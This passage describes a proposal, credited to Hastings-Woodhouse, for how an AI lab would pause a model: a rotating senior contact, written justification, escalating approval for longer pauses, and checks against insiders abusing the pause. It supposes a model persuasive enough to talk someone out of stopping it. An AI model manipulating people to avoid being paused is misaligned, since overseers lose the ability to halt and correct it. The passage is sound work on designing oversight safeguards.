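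Hastings-Woodhouse would arrange the pause differently. The engineer would ask a designated contact to carry it out, and senior staff would take turns in that role. The engineer would have to justify the pause in a report, perhaps within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The contact would also not interact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk someone out of stopping it. This arrangement is safer against a manipulative model, but the contact might not answer the phone at 2:40 in the morning.

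Either arrangement could let a disgruntled employee or a spy delay the lab's work by inventing dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse considers having staff request a pause instead, subject to quick review, but worries that a fast-moving danger might cause harm before the review is finished. Requiring senior approval for long pauses seems the better safeguard. A saboteur in the hypothetical lab could waste only a few hours at a time, and would have to give a name and a reason for each pause.
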